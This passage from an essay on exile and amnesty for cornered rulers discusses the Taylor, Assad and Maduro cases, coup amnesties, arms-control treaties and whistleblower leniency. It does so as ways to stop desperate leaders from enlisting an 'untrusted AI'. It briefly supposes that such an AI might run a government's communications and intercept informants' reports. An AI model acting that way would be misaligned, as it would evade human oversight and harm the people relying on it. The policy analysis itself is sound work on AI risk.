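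The end of the Cold War could explain part of the change, because the superpowers no longer had much reason to shelter fallen allies. Krcmaric finds no gap between culpable and other leaders from 1989 to 1997, but nine years contain few exiles. Stronger evidence against this explanation is that other leaders kept going into exile at nearly the same rate after 1998. The study therefore gives good support to the idea that safe exits affect whether leaders fight on, but much weaker support to the idea that they affect how leaders fight, since a longer war is not necessarily a riskier one.

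The threat of prosecution could encourage rebel leaders to go into exile but rulers to stay. *The Narrowing Path* (2024), a preprint that follows rebel leaders from 1989 to 2017, finds that those implicated in serious abuses are more likely to seek exile when their home government is more exposed to international justice, even though fewer countries are safe for them. A ruler with an army is hard to arrest at home, while a rebel leader may already be in danger there.

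The choice of host matters too. *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?* (Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch, 2017) counts 52 countries that have taken in at least one dictator since 1946. Dictators often go to the former colonial power, and they tend to avoid democracies unless the democracy is a powerful ally. In January 2017 Yahya Jammeh of Gambia, who had lost an election and refused to step down, left for Equatorial Guinea, a dictatorship that is not a member of the International Criminal Court. West African states had threatened to remove him by force. Together with the African Union and the United Nations, they had also promised to respect his security and said that no country would suffer for hosting him. Because the threat and the promise were both believable and came at the same time, his case cannot show which one led him to leave.

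### Taylor, Assad and Maduro

Charles Taylor, by then president of Liberia, gave up power in 2003 in return for exile in Nigeria, and the civil war ended within weeks. Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, announced that he would not hand Taylor to an international court. Human rights groups and Western governments, including some that had helped arrange the deal, pressed him to do so, and President George W. Bush refused to meet Obasanjo until he agreed. Nigeria gave Taylor up in 2006, and a court set up with the United Nations sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Krcmaric explains that such promises are fragile because a ruler in office will resist pressure to save his own life, while a host gains little from protecting a fallen ruler and soon decides it isn't worth the trouble. The deal's collapse gave later rulers a reason to doubt similar offers.

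Russia has a better record as a host. Askar Akayev, whom protesters overthrew in Kyrgyzstan in 2005, lived there for 16 years, and Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine's president until 2014, is still there, according to Good Authority. In August 2026 a Damascus court sentenced Bashar al-Assad to death in his absence. A Russian deputy foreign minister called Assad's asylum irrevocable, as UNN's *Russia refused to hand over Bashar al-Assad to Syria* (2026) reports. The death sentence may even protect him, because a treaty of 2022 between the two countries generally rules out extradition for crimes punishable by death, according to Outlook India's *Where is Bashar al-Assad?*

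But Russia also wants good relations with Syria's new government, which is negotiating over the future of Russia's bases there. Putin appears to have little use for Assad, according to *Bashar Assad's lonely Moscow exile* (Perry, 2026). In The World's report *Deposed Syrian President Bashar al-Assad sentenced to death* (2026), the Syria specialist Joshua Landis expects Russia to keep Assad as long as Putin is in power and thinks the question will reopen afterwards. A leader weighing a similar offer would have to guess how long his protector will stay in power.

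Assad fought for more than 13 years and went into exile only when rebels reached Damascus. *Assad's final hours in Syria* (Nakhoul, Gebeily and colleagues, 2024) reports that he told commanders Russian help was on the way and hid his plans from his brother. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) reported a statement in his name claiming that he meant to keep fighting and that Russia made him leave. In either version, he had a refuge when his army collapsed, and he did not make a last stand. The refuge probably made that easier, but it did little to shorten the war.

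Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela refused to leave, though on 21 November 2025 he told President Donald Trump by phone that he would step down in return for a full amnesty for himself and his family, the closing of his case at the International Criminal Court and the lifting of sanctions on more than 100 officials. Trump rejected most of this and gave him a week to leave, according to StratNews Global's *Maduro Runs Out Of Options After Failed Trump Call*, which draws on Reuters. NDTV's *Nicolas Maduro Rejected Asylum Offers While US Planned His Capture* summarises a Washington Post investigation that describes later efforts to arrange his exit, involving Russia, Turkey and the Vatican. Under the Russian offer he would have kept his money, and Putin would have guaranteed his safety.

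American forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, 36 years to the day after they took Panama's ruler Manuel Noriega, as Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) note in *Trump captures Maduro after ‘large-scale strike’ on Venezuela*. Maduro is in a Brooklyn jail, and his trial is due to begin on 14 June 2027, according to Orinoco Tribune's *Judge Analisa Torres Takes Over President Nicolás Maduro Case*.

Parts of this account are disputed. The Vatican said the leaked version of its conversation was inaccurate, and Turkey's president, Erdoğan, said he had heard nothing of a plan to bring Maduro there, according to Turkish Minute (2026). American officials also had a motive to describe their offers as generous. If the reports are broadly right, Maduro refused because he expected to hold on until the next election. With exile worth 0.6, a leader who believes he has more than a 60% chance of keeping power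 will turn down even an offer he trusts completely. He would also have little reason to enlist an untrusted AI. The danger is that he learns he was wrong after the offer has expired, when he has hours left and no other way out.

### Objections to letting leaders go

Letting a murderous ruler retire in comfort is unjust to his victims and may encourage other rulers to kill. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, argues that denying exile to rulers who commit atrocities can both deter atrocities and prolong wars. Rulers who want to keep exile open have a reason to avoid atrocities, while those who have already committed them have a reason to keep fighting.

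A narrower offer avoids some of this problem. Governments could leave the rules on atrocities as they are and withdraw the offer of exile from any leader who enlists an untrusted AI. In the example above, enlisting the AI would then be worth at most 0.25 to the leader and fighting on without it would be worth 0.62, so he would refuse however loyal he thought the AI was. The threat could work even with only an 18% chance of discovery, since enlisting an AI he trusted completely would then be worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.82 × 0.6 = 0.619, just under 0.62. But a leader who has already committed atrocities may have no credible offer of exile to lose.

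Exile also does not protect the people a leader leaves behind. In March 2025, three months after Assad fled, about 1,400 people, most of them civilians, died in massacres on Syria's coast. UN News (2025) reports that the Alawites, the religious minority from which Assad drew much of his support, were still being targeted months later. The BBC's *War crimes likely committed in Syria coastal violence, UN says* reports that United Nations investigators found no evidence that the new government had ordered the killings, and concluded that fighters linked to the old regime had probably committed war crimes too. A leader who cares what happens to his community, or a general who belongs to it, would value exile in Moscow at much less than 0.6.

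Protecting a whole group takes more than a flight abroad. It might require foreign peacekeepers, places in the new army or an amnesty for everyone below a certain rank, which a collapsing government may not have time to negotiate. The offer also has to reach the people who control the weapons. If Assad's air defences had depended on an AI, the commanders he deceived would have been left in charge of it with no refuge of their own. Washington's dealings with Venezuela show that an offer can bypass the leader. Maduro's deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, took over after his capture and met many American demands. In April the United States lifted its sanctions on her (Brown and Perez, 2026, *Former Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro’s trial set to begin in June 2027*).

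Finally, Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2023) argue in *I'll Be Back?* that exiled leaders can destabilise the countries they left. A ruler who took a copy of a capable AI and enough money to run it would be harder to contain than one who took only the money. An exile agreement would therefore need to make him surrender any copies, and the host country would have to check that he had.

### Plotters, and states that cannot leave

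Governments sometimes offer coup plotters an amnesty to end an attempt quickly. In the earlier example, an officer choosing sides valued backing the winner at 1, staying loyal to a government that falls at −2 and joining a failed coup at −5. Once he has joined, he gains nothing by changing sides if the government will punish him anyway. If an amnesty raises the value of having left a coup that fails from −5 to 0, he leaves as soon as he thinks the coup's chance of success is below about 63%. The ringleaders would then have fewer people to help them connect weapons to an AI.

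The drawback is that expecting an amnesty makes officers readier to join the next coup. If they expect to lose only 2 by joining a failed coup, they will join when they think it has a 50% chance, instead of two-thirds. In Turkey in the 1960s, Colonel Talat Aydemir gave up his first attempt after the prime minister promised not to prosecute, and he tried again 15 months later. Offering the amnesty only to followers, and only for a few hours, would reduce this effect but leave the ringleaders as desperate as before.

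Exile is not an option for a state that fears decline, and its leaders may not be in personal danger. The state needs assurance that its rival will not exploit a future advantage. In the earlier example of preventive war, peace was possible if the declining state's chance of winning fell only slightly. An agreement to slow the shift in power could therefore prevent the war, if both sides could verify it.

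The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was an agreement of this kind. It limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3, and the three countries agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japan's navy came to resent the ratio, and Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936. Even so, the treaty restrained an arms race for more than a decade, largely because battleships are easy to count. Governments could count large data centres too, but they could not easily see how capable a rival's models were or what the rival had connected them to.

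### Limiting access and rewarding those who report

Some leaders will refuse any offer. A ruler who wants to destroy his country, as Hitler seems to have wanted in 1945, or a cult leader who welcomes the end of the world has no use for a safe retirement. Measures that keep capable AI away from such leaders can work whatever their motives. Companies can protect their models from theft, and governments can restrict the supply of chips and press developers not to publish the most dangerous models. These measures do little about models whose weights are already public.

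Restrictions can also increase the fear that drives the gamble, as the American oil embargo did in Japan in 1941. Chip limits on a besieged minor regime probably carry less of this risk than limits on a major power, because the minor regime already fears the worst.

Governments could also make a standing offer of leniency to anyone who reports that their side is enlisting an untrusted AI, or who disconnects it. The idea is untested, and its closest parallel is leniency for members of price-fixing cartels. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised immunity to the first company that confesses to a cartel, provided it meets certain conditions. The department says applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The promise works partly because every member fears that another will confess first. Engineers and officers in a failing regime might feel the same fear, particularly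 if they expected their leader to fall.

A cartel member who confesses in return for leniency deals with a court that will still exist next year, but an officer in a besieged capital may have to trust his enemies to honor an amnesty. The amnesty would need to come from several governments and include asylum for his family. It would also have to cover only the use of the AI, since immunity for other crimes would bring back the problem of rewarding atrocities. Letting the leader claim it too would weaken the threat to withdraw his offer of exile, because he might enlist the AI and confess only when it began to go wrong. But it would also give him a reason to stop once he had started.

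False reports are another danger, because an enemy could use one to justify bombing a data centre. An informant would therefore have to supply evidence that others could check, such as access records or the location of the computers. He would also have to send it through a channel the AI could not read, and by then the AI might be running his government's communications.
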